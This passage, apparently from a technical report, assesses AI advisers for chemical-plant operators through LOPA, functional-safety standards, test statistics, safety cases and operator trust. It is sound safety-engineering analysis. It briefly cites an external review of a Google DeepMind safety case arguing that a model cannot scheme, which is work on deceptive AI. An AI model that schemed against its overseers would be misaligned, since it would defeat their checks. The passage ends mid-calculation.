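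Analysts can apply the same procedure inside the software. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. The range check in the formaldehyde system could do this if the diagram were wrong and the network were right. The paper also encourages analysts to include training, human oversight and regulation in the control structure. They might then notice, for example, that the supplier can change the model without anyone telling the people who train the operators.

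### What each method misses

HAZOP is probably better than STPA at finding physical causes, since the team goes through the equipment and asks what a blocked line or a stuck sensor would do. It also prompts the team to consider errors involving the wrong tank. STPA has no separate heading for such errors, and analysts who drew only one tank in their control structure could overlook them.

Conversely, a HAZOP team could miss the flow that stays at 5.6 for too long, because the recommendation met its intent and so shows no deviation. The team might still apply the guide word "more" to duration, but STPA requires analysts to consider duration every time. STPA is also more likely to reveal conflicts between controllers, such as when a supervisor orders one action by telephone while the screen displays a different recommendation.

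Both methods find missing and late advice, so a company with little time could use HAZOP for the sensors and equipment that feed the system, and keep STPA for the loop between the software, the operator and the supervisor. Neither method estimates how likely bad advice is, so the company can't use the results alone to judge whether its operators are safer with the system or without it.

### Earning credit as a protection layer

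Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) puts rough numbers on one accident scenario at a time. The engineers estimate how often the initiating event happens and multiply by the probability of failure on demand of every layer that could stop it:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Analysts compare the estimated accident frequency with the frequency the company tolerates. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) works through a case in which an operator closes the wrong valve once in ten years and the response to the resulting alarm fails one time in ten. That leaves one unchecked event in a hundred years. If the company tolerates one in a thousand years, the automatic shutdown may fail on no more than one demand in ten.

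The calculation is easy, and most of the argument is about which layers it may include. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* gives the usual tests: a layer must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, apply these tests to a person who responds to an alarm. The response must be able to prevent the accident, and the operator must have time to complete it. No single failure may disable both this layer and another. The company must also hold drills to confirm that operators can carry out the response, and audit the records.

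For the test of independence, a layer includes everything it needs to work, including the operator and the small valves and pipes that connect a sensor to the process. An operator whose error started the event gets no credit for stopping it, because the fatigue, distraction or faulty instruction behind the error may still be there. Rajeshkumar M. also states this rule, but the example of the wrong valve follows it only if somebody else answers the alarm. If the same operator answers it, the shutdown has to be ten times as reliable, with no more than one failure in a hundred demands.

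Bridges and colleagues also describe storage spheres where operators watch a level reading to decide when to switch to the next sphere. If they fail to switch in time, the alarm on that reading gets no credit, since the reading is part of the cause. A second alarm, on a transmitter that belongs to the safety instrumented system, could get credit because it leaves more than an hour to act. For that credit, the study team required that the response be in a troubleshooting guide and that every operator practise it once a year.

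A supplier might still ask the company to count AI advice as one layer and the alarm with its operator as another. If the two share a sensor, they fail the test of independence. Giving the AI its own sensor would remove that problem, and a disagreement between the two sensors could be a useful warning. But the same operator would still have to read the advice and respond to the alarm, and could miss both if overloaded or called away.

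### What IEC 61511 and industry guidance allow

IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. It requires companies to include the operator's role when they design, analyse and validate these systems, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026). HSE confirms that the standard allows an operator to be part of a safety instrumented system. Rajeshkumar M. cites guidance in the standard that everything needed for a manual safety action, including the button, its wiring, the control logic, and the operator's procedure and training, belongs to the safety function.

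If operators could not choose the right action without the AI's diagnosis, the company would have to show that the AI also meets the standard. To keep the AI outside the safety function, the company should be able to show that operators can respond correctly from the alarm and the written procedure with the AI switched off. Drills without the AI would provide evidence of this and prepare operators for when it breaks down.

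Bridges and colleagues strictly apply the factor-of-ten limit on credit for an operator's response in LOPA, while Rajeshkumar M. allows more if a human reliability analysis supports it. Bridges and colleagues normally want operators to finish within half the time the process takes to become dangerous. They also want more than five minutes for a response from the control room and more than ten if somebody has to go out into the plant. Rajeshkumar M. gives 10 to 15 minutes. If experts think the operator has less than 15 minutes, Bridges and colleagues do not accept their judgement alone and ask for a calculation or drill results.

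The time must include the diagnosis. They allow five minutes for it in a simple process and ten in a complex one, provided the operator has a tool such as a troubleshooting guide. They allow no credit for a fault that nobody has foreseen. This rule is hard to dispute, because a company cannot drill its operators on a fault it has not thought of. A supplier may still find it harsh, since help with unfamiliar faults is one of the main attractions of an AI adviser.

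### Estimating how often operators fail

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person fails at a task. Much of it comes from the nuclear industry. Bridges and colleagues cite 1983 figures by Alan Swain, under which a nuclear control-room worker has a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with 10 minutes to think and 99% with 40 minutes. They base their own estimates on SPAR-H, a 2005 method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that multiplies a basic error rate by factors for the working conditions. Their version also accounts for practice:

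PFD = 0.0008 × PF × (factors for working conditions)

PF = (250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)²

where n is the number of times a year that each operator practises the response or carries it out for real. With one practice a year, PF is about 27.5 and the failure rate is 2.2%. With four it is about 1%. These figures assume ideal conditions, which the paper calls very rare. Slight fatigue, which it treats as normal in the industry, doubles the rate, and time pressure doubles it again. With one practice a year, that gives 8.8%, just inside the 10% needed for credit.

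The factors for advice could lower or raise the estimate. An obvious diagnosis has a factor of 0.2, which would reduce 8.8% to 1.8%. Displays with some unclear labels have a factor of 2, which would raise 8.8% to 17.6% and lose the credit. Procedures that are no more than 75% accurate have a factor of 20. The paper describes this, too, as normal in the process industry, so many plants could gain more from correcting their procedures than from adding an adviser. No factor describes advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so an analyst who enters 0.2 because the AI names a fault is assuming that the diagnosis is correct.

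The second digit of each of these results deserves little confidence. Bridges and colleagues say that even excellent plants only approach a failure rate of about one in ten, or slightly better, when diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm. The formula's 2.2% is far below that. HSE warns that human reliability methods need expert users and are open to user error.

The methods also may not suit modern control rooms. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *NuHF-Claw* that fixed multipliers miss the errors people make while navigating digital screens. Their alternative for nuclear plants continuously estimates the operator's error probability and holds back AI recommendations when the risk is too high. However, a language model helps produce that estimate, so the safeguard would need its own assessment.

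A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring how its own operators respond to alarms. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies, in which a supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Operators succeeded in all 98 drills, which covered twelve alarms. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against time limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

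These results are encouraging but show less than they seem to. Most of the alarms had only five or ten drills each. If operators failed one time in five, all five drills would still succeed about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, a company needs 29 consecutive successes. The 98 drills together easily meet this standard, provided that the alarms and operators are similar enough to combine, as the companies believed they were. But operators learned of the alarm from the card, so the drills did not test whether they would notice it among others. According to the paper, such results may also need adjusting for the stress of a real event. A company that buys an advisory system could repeat the drills with correct advice, with wrong advice and with none.

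### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. An operator without advice fails on 10% of demands. With correct advice, the operator fails on 4%, which is optimistic in view of the practical limit just mentioned. When the advice is wrong, the operator follows it half the time and then always fails. In the other half the operator rejects it and fails 10% of the time, as if there had been no advice. Wrong advice therefore leads to failure on

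0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55% of demands.

If w is the share of demands on which the advice is wrong, the overall failure rate is

F = 0.04 × (1 − w) + 0.55 × w = 0.04 + 0.51w

With 2% wrong advice, F is about 5%, so the system halves the operator's failures. If many upsets begin with a failed sensor that also feeds the AI, so that 30% of the advice is wrong, F rises to about 19%, nearly twice the rate with no advice. F equals the 10% rate with no advice when 0.04 + 0.51w = 0.10, where w is the fraction of advice that is wrong, so the break-even point is about 11.8% wrong advice.

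With one demand in ten years, the yearly figures are:

| | Wrong advice | Failures per demand | Failures per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory system | – | 10% | 0.010 | 100 years |
| Mostly correct advice | 2% | 5.0% | 0.0050 | 200 years |
| Break-even | 11.8% | 10% | 0.010 | 100 years |
| Failed sensor also feeds the AI | 30% | 19.3% | 0.0193 | 52 years |

A failure here means the deviation gets past the operator. If an automatic shutdown that backs up the operator fails once in a hundred demands, the 200 years become 20,000 and the 52 years become about 5,200. The shutdown must not also depend on the failed sensor, or it could fail in the same upsets where the advice is wrong.

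The share of wrong advice, w, has to refer to demands. A supplier might truthfully report 98% accuracy over a year of ordinary operation, but upsets make up very little of that year. The faults that cause upsets can also corrupt the AI's input data, so its accuracy may be lowest when the operator needs it. The safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use, should therefore support the value of w with tests on realistic faults, including failed sensors.

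The break-even point also depends on how often operators follow wrong advice, which simulator experiments can measure. If they followed it 80% of the time instead of half, the break-even point would fall to 7.7%, and if they followed it only 20% of the time, the break-even point would rise to 25%. A smaller benefit from correct advice would lower the break-even point even more. If correct advice reduced failures only from 10% to 8%, the break-even point would be 4.3%.

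LOPA treats the good and bad results unequally. The usual limit of a factor of ten prevents the company from claiming the improvement from 10% to 5%, but at 19% the operator's response no longer qualifies for any credit. In Rajeshkumar M.'s example, the automatic shutdown would then have to be ten times as reliable. A company therefore cannot use an adviser to justify spending less on its other protection layers.

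Advice can itself cause upsets, which the example has so far left out. Suppose the system recommends 200 set-point changes a year in normal operation, one in a thousand is dangerous, and operators follow half of the dangerous ones. This adds one upset every ten years, which doubles the number of demands. If operators still failed on only 5% of all upsets, there would be one failure in about 100 years, no better than without the system. Under the rule of Bridges and colleagues, an operator who has just entered a bad set point also gets no credit for catching the result. The LOPA estimate would then be about one failure in ten years. This is a good reason to keep advice on upsets separate from advice on efficiency, and to require a separate justification for each.

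### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies the system

Functional safety standards had little to offer on AI when the international standards bodies published their first technical report on the subject. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, notes that mature standards did not cover AI and that some expressly forbade it. It describes methods and risks without setting requirements. Its example of a classification sorts uses of AI by their effect on a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there:

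| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible case in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | Software that shuts down a reactor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make automated decisions | A diagnosis that the operator needs for a credited manual shutdown |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps engineers to design the shutdown logic |
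| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A tool that helps engineers to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Advice that reduces or increases the number of upsets |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect because of sufficient separation | Delivery planning on a separate business network |

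Of the plant cases, only the level C example, a change in the demand rate, comes from the report. The others are illustrations. A second scale rates the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards, and the higher classes cover technology that does not meet this condition. An influence diagram with tables taken from the gas law should be easier to review this way than a neural network, but a company would have to show that the diagram qualifies for Class I.

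An advisory system with no safety credit fits level C best. Level D would be hard to defend, even if the AI had no connection to the control network, because the operator can read its advice on one screen and act on it at another. If the company relies on the advice for a credited response, the system moves to A2. Software that acts unless the operator objects would belong in A1 if it performs a safety function.

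Level C should not be a way to avoid scrutiny. According to a note in TR 5469, the level includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The system in the worked example meets this description when 2% of its advice is wrong, but not when 30% is, because it then nearly doubles the operator's failures. It would also be a narrow reading of TR 5469 for a supplier to argue that it does not apply because it offers no method for AI that serves as information for users. TR 5469 also covers human factors and non-technical safety functions, and the operator's failure rate doesn't depend on what the supplier calls the advice.

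The successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, and Part 3 gives examples of application. The project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that Part 3 was still a committee draft when its voting period closed on 11 April 2026. A company that signs a contract before all three parts are published should include its own requirements, such as the usage level, the sensors that the AI may share with other layers, and the highest acceptable share of wrong advice during upsets. It can also require the supplier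 to review the system against TS 22440 once the series is complete.

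## Testing whether the advice is good enough

An adviser can halve the operator's failures or double them, depending mostly on how much of its advice is wrong during upsets. The plant company has to measure that share before any operator relies on the system. Because upsets are rare, most of the evidence will come from staged tests.

### From recorded upsets to the live plant

Testing starts with a written statement of the conditions that the advice covers. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) require this statement in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York, and want the system to check during use that its assumptions still hold. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has a pedestrian detector meant only for daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.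 For the methanol tank, the statement might cover steady production, a range of pump speeds, pressure and flow sensors that work, and two faults: failed automatic control and a failed nitrogen supply. The statement would exclude start-up until somebody had tested the advice for it.

Engineers can then replay recorded upsets, giving the software only the data available at each moment, and compare its diagnosis with what investigators later found. Recordings contain real sensor noise, which simulators often reproduce badly, but they are a poor test of recommended actions. If the operator closed a valve and the software would have advised opening it, the recording cannot show what opening it would have done. Engineers can test that in a simulator by running the same fault with and without the advice.

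In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) made this comparison for language models on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone. The models' commands went straight to the plant, as if an operator followed every recommendation. In one run, a drum collecting condensed product began to leak at minute 10. With no intervention, the plant shut down at about minute 46. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, lowered the target level in the leaking drum, which drew liquid out faster, and the plant shut down at about minute 23. The command was within its permitted range, so a test that only checked whether commands were valid would have passed it.

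Engineers next try to make the system fail. They make a sensor stick, drift or drop out, or swap two sensors' signals. They also try conditions outside the written statement, such as a start-up or a fault that nobody modelled. In those conditions, the correct output is "no diagnosis", and a confident recommendation counts as a failure even if it helps. Declining to recommend a fix can also be right for covered faults. In four of the 20 scenarios that Vyas and Mercangöz used, all four involving lost cooling, none of the single actions they evaluated could keep the plant within its limits, and the best choice was to escalate. If testers gave credit only for recoveries, suppliers would have a reason to build systems that always suggest something.

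CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for that purpose, then on a realistic non-production system with real control hardware, and only then in production. Real hardware exposes delays that a simulator can hide. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated clock while the software worked, and their slowest combination of model and checks averaged 405 seconds per decision. One of their pump failures shuts the plant down in about 414 seconds, so on a running plant that advice would probably have come too late.

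In the last stage, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment, the system runs on live data while the existing arrangements stay in charge. An adviser's recommendations would go to a log that operators cannot see. Three months of this give a good estimate of the false alarm rate, but a plant with ten upsets a year will have only two or three upsets in that time.

### Why average accuracy misleads

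Suppose a detector checks the plant once an hour, which makes 8,760 checks a year. Ten of these fall during a real upset, and the detector catches 95% of them. The share of its alerts that are real is

share real = (d × r) / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where d is the share of upsets it detects, r is the share of checks that fall during an upset, and f is the share of normal checks that produce a false alarm. The result depends heavily on f:

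| | False alarms in 0.1% of checks | False alarms in 1% of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets detected in a year | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms in a year | about 9 | about 88 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 52% | 10% |
| Accuracy over all checks | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The accuracy figures in the two cases differ by less than a percentage point, yet about half the alerts are real in one case and one in ten in the other. A detector that never raised an alert would also be 99.9% accurate, because 8,750 of the 8,760 checks are normal. CISA therefore asks companies to compare the false alarms they expect with the base rate of real events.

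A false alarm rate per check also means little unless the supplier says how often the software checks. At one check a minute, a 0.1% rate produces about 526 false alarms a year, although many would come in runs and feel like a single episode. A contract should state the number of false alarms per week.

The mix of cases in a test can mislead in the same way. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) trained a conventional statistical model to sort runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, into normal operation and five faults. On 150 new runs, 25 of each kind, the model was right 83% of the time. Kim's error counts show that it recognised 91% of the faults but misclassified 14 of the 25 normal runs as faults. On a plant that is nearly always normal, its accuracy would fall to about 44%, and almost all of its alerts would be false. Kim was studying how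 language models use a second opinion and did not propose the model as an alarm, but a buyer who saw only the 83% could think it would work as one.

### What a run of successes proves

A supplier may report 300 trials without a single harmful recommendation. To see what this proves, let p be the chance of a harmful recommendation in one trial. The chance that n independent trials contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which

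(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a harmful recommendation show only that the rate of harmful recommendations is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without one. A single harmful recommendation among the 300 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

In the earlier worked example, the adviser stopped being useful when about 11.8% of its advice was wrong. About 26 trials without a wrong recommendation would support an error rate below that, and 150 would support the 2% rate at which the system halved the operator's failures. Either number is manageable on a simulator, but a plant with ten upsets a year would take 15 years to produce 150.

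The trials must be independent, which is usually the weakest part of such claims. If engineers run 20 faults 15 times each with slightly different noise, and the software makes the same decision every time, they have closer to 20 independent trials than 300, and the limit is near 15%. The trials must also resemble the upsets the plant expects, because testing 300 valve faults doesn't show how the software handles a failed sensor. If the supplier corrects the model after a failure, passing the same trials no longer counts as evidence, because the developers have now fitted the model to them. Hawkins and colleagues require test data that the developers have not used and verification that is independent of development.

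### Limiting what a learned model can recommend

Since testing cannot rule out every error, designers put a check between the learned model and the operator. Each kind of check lets some errors through:

| Check | How it works | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model | Vetoes values outside a calculated range, or forecasts the result of an action | Errors in the physical model, bad readings that both models use, harm that comes after the forecast ends |
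| Written rules | Demand evidence, authority and the correct procedure steps | A permitted and well-documented action that makes things worse |
| Reported uncertainty | Shows the operator how confident the model is, or that the readings are unlike its training data | Confident mistakes, a faulty sensor with a plausible reading |
| Abstention | Withholds advice when confidence is low | Confident mistakes; it also leaves the operator alone with the hardest upsets |

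The range check in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' formaldehyde system relies on a physical model. Suppose the tank's pressure sensor sticks at a high value while the real pressure falls. If the influence diagram and the neural network both read that sensor, the diagram calculates a range that is too low, the network picks a flow within that range, and the check passes. A second pressure sensor would expose the error, and comparing the nitrogen flowing in with the methanol flowing out might also expose it.

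Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking a language model's proposals: no check beyond a valid format, a second call to the same language model, a 30-minute forecast with a physical model, a set of written rules, and the rules with a forecast. With no intervention at all, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With the models in charge, it stopped this often:

| Language model | No check | Second call | Forecast | Rules | Rules and forecast |
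|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the top row, the model could intervene every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted, which gave it more chances to do damage. The checks helped most there and with Llama, the smallest of the three open models. Having the model review its own proposal made results worse in both cases, perhaps because the same errors affect both calls. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The rules also required the model to fill in a structured record of its evidence, which may have improved Llama's actions more than the rules themselves did. In a separate test, the rules blocked 12 of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals.

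The forecasts had an advantage that no real plant can offer, because the checking model was an exact copy of the simulator and each forecast began from the true state of the simulated plant. Five of the 20 scenarios included a biased pressure sensor, alone or with other faults, but the checking model always had the correct pressure. The experiment therefore did not test how well a forecast works when it starts from the same wrong reading that the advice was based on.

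Engineers need to test the system's reported uncertainty separately. A stated confidence of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten such recommendations are right. Engineers have to check this on plant upsets, because a model can be well calibrated in normal operation and badly overconfident outside it. A sensor stuck at its usual value is a particular problem because its readings look normal.

Abstention can make a system look better than it is. If the software gives advice in 60 of 100 test upsets and is right in 57 of them, the supplier can claim 95% accuracy, although the operator got correct help in only 57% of the upsets. A company should ask for both figures. It should also set the threshold below which the plant goes back to its non-AI tools, as CISA recommends.

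### How accurate recent systems are

Kim gave numerical summaries of the 150 Tennessee Eastman runs to seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models saw the summaries alone and then with the statistical model's diagnosis added:

| Source of the diagnosis | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 35% |
| Language models shown the statistical diagnosis | 23% |
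| Statistical model alone | 17% |

A company that tested only the language models, before and after adding the statistical tool, would see an improvement of almost 13 percentage points. It could then install a system that is less accurate than one of its components. Kim recommends comparing the combined system with its best single component, which takes almost no extra work once the tests have been run.

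Choosing the right source in every case would have left only 7% wrong, fewer than either source alone. The language models mostly failed by ignoring good advice. In the 295 cases where only the statistical model was right, they stayed wrong 140 times. In the 99 cases where only the language model was right, wrong advice led it to change to an incorrect answer 15 times. Kim then told the models to weigh both sources without deferring to either, and they adopted fewer wrong diagnoses but ignored more right ones. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it described the statistical diagnosis as a prior and not as physical evidence.

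The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the 15 corrections it was offered. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of its corrections, but it also abandoned nine of the 12 correct answers that the statistical model contradicted. A company therefore has to test the exact model it will install, and test again when the supplier changes it.

The diagnoses in Vyas and Mercangöz's study had similar error rates. When the monitoring software first confirmed a problem, GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios, the larger GPT-5 mini in 18, and a simple program that matches symptoms in 14. Each had a true fault among its top three in all 20. This supports showing operators a short list, although that gives them more work during an upset. By the rule of three, 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a miss rate of about 15%.

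There is less evidence about procedures. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested software that turns written nuclear procedures into actions on the control screens. Six graduate students worked through five tasks on a reactor simulator, and the main reported benefit was a shorter completion time. A trial this small could not establish that the error rate is low.

All of these results come from simulators. A better system could still give good advice, since the models in *OperAItor* were small and well behind the best of late 2026. But diagnostic error rates of 10% to 35% are close to or above the break-even point in the worked example, so a supplier who claims a 2% error rate should have to show the trials that support it.

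### Building the safety case

The test results become useful to a decision-maker as part of a safety case, which consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, stress that the claim holds only in a stated context. "The adviser is safe" is too vague to test. A better claim is that, in steady production with working sensors, no more than 2% of its recommendations on nitrogen faults are wrong. AMLAS builds the case in six stages, which might look like this for the nitrogen adviser:

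| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company knows how the advice could contribute to an accident | Hazard study, written operating conditions |
| Requirements | A 2% limit on wrong advice keeps the risk acceptable | Break-even calculation, trials with operators |
| Data | The data include rare faults and failed sensors | List of the data and of known gaps |
| Model learning | Developers never used the final test data | Development records |
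| Verification | Wrong advice is below 2% | 150 independent trials without an error |
| Deployment | The system works with the plant's real equipment and tolerates its predicted errors | Hardware tests, shadow log, record of erroneous outputs |

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For verification, it must include three premises: the 150 trials were independent, they had the same mix of faults as the plant, and the simulator behaves like the real tank. If any of these is untrue, the trials don't support the claim, even if every result is genuine.

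Hawkins and colleagues also want the requirements to account for human factors, including automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it). A supplier therefore cannot justify a looser accuracy target by saying that operators will catch mistakes, unless experiments show that operators do.

AMLAS is designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues note that they are not primarily concerned with large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to software that learns by trial and error, as the formaldehyde system's network does. The method also covers only the learned component, whereas *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole system. This suits an adviser better because much of its risk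 comes from how people use it.

### The charge of confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and their task is to argue that it is safe. Critics, most prominently Leveson, object that this encourages them to collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" because it missed the key dangers. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accept that the criticism is credible.

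Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, replies that the remedy is a better process, in which the writers must look for challenges to each step of the argument before they continue. A challenge can be evidence that the claim is false. For the nitrogen adviser, one example is the wrong valve diagnosis that the formaldehyde system displayed for ten seconds. A challenge can also be a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the simulator and the influence diagram use the same equations for the tank, their agreement is weak evidence about the real tank. The writers record each challenge and either answer it or change the system or the claim. Independent reviewers then examine the result.

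*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its own AI models. They found new concerns that materially affected what the case covered and how far it could support a decision, even though they had little contact with the developer and no access to the underlying hazard analysis. One review cannot show that external review makes systems safer, and reviewers can be biased too, especially if the supplier pays them. The plant company should choose and pay the reviewers itself, let them design some of the failed-sensor trials, and require the supplier to hand over all its test results, including every failure.

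## Measuring whether operators rely on the advice when they should

The amount of wrong advice a plant can tolerate depends on how often its operators follow that advice. The break-even point of 11.8% assumed that they follow half of it, and only a trial with operators can measure the actual share. A supplier may instead offer a survey showing that operators trust the system, so a buyer needs to know what trust is and how it relates to what operators do.

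### Trust, misuse and disuse

In a widely used definition from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), trust is the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In the paper's model, experience and reputation shape an operator's beliefs about the system, and those beliefs shape the attitude. The attitude then shapes what the operator intends to do, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. An operator may trust the nitrogen advice but have no time to read it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether the operator relies on the advice.

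Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See describe this match in terms of calibration, which is whether the level of trust is too high or too low; resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes; and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system. Suppose an adviser is right 98% of the time about failed valves but only 60% of the time when a pressure sensor is faulty. An operator who expects 95% accuracy in every upset may be well calibrated on average but will accept too much of its advice when a sensor fails.

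Operators need specific knowledge of an adviser to develop specific trust in it. Lee and See distinguish knowledge of a system's performance (its record), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers meant it for). An operator who knows only that the adviser has a good record cannot tell when it is about to go wrong. An operator who also knows that the adviser and the alarm read the same sensor has reason to doubt both when the reading is odd.

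In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting or underusing it "disuse". Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the detector's sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is.

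They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. So if most operators in a trial follow wrong advice during an alarm flood, the cause is more likely to be the design of the system or the size of the crew than carelessness.

### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. Their argument builds on *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which holds that trusting people means relying on their good will, and that relying on their habits is less than trust. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, but Kant's neighbours, who used his regular routine as a clock, relied only on his habits. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

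*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this test to AI. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to its errors. But the system has no good will towards them, and nobody can hold it morally responsible, so it can disappoint people without betraying them. Ryan concludes that people only rely on AI, rather than trust it. In practice, calling AI "trustworthy" could divert responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

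Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, replies that another form of trust needs no good will. Climbers who trust a rope have stopped thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field may have to rely on the ground without trusting it, testing every step. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, also argues that people really trust inanimate objects.

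*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) offers a different reply. It treats trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a common core. In both, the trusted party is reliable, has some further quality, and matters to someone who is vulnerable. For AI, the further quality is ethical and includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. One of the paper's examples is software that detects skin cancer well in tests but performs worse on dark skin. Ryan could answer that the software is simply unreliable for patients with dark skin, so the example does not clearly require a second notion.

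An assessor can leave philosophers to decide whether "trust" is the right word, but should learn from both sides. Ryan's worry is a good reason to replace "trustworthy" in a supplier's documents with a claim that somebody can test and answer for, such as the 2% limit on wrong advice. Nguyen's account suggests measuring whether operators have stopped checking. A log of accepted advice is not enough for this, because an operator who looks at the pressure trend before accepting a recommendation leaves the same entry as one who accepts it at once. The difference shows only when a recommendation is wrong. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) adds that if only people can be trusted, distrust of a machine becomes harder to express. An operator's distrust may be the first sign of a fault, so the company needs a way to record it whichever account of trust is right.

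### Scoring what operators do

Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* that researchers cannot observe trust directly. Researchers have to infer it, usually from questionnaires, and the answers can be a poor guide to behaviour. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment with a scale meant to measure complacency about automation. Under one condition, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7%.

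Operators may also have reasons to resist advice that are unrelated to its quality. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Venger and Dozortsev, 2023) describes a "motivational trap". An operator who rejects correct advice or accepts wrong advice looks unskilled, and one who accepts correct advice shows that the machine was at least as quick. Only rejecting wrong advice makes the operator look good. Operators who fear for their jobs might therefore express more doubt in a survey than they act on during an upset.

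A trial should therefore score decisions. Testers can insert seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations, and count how operators respond. In this invented example, two crews each receive 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are seeded errors:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 171 | 153 |
| Right advice rejected | 9 | 27 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 | 4 |
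| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 179 | 169 |

Crew A makes ten more correct decisions. But suppose that following a wrong recommendation costs 50 times as much as rejecting a right one, because the operator who rejects good advice still has the alarms and procedures. Counting a rejected right recommendation as 1, the losses are

Crew A: 12 × 50 + 9 = 609

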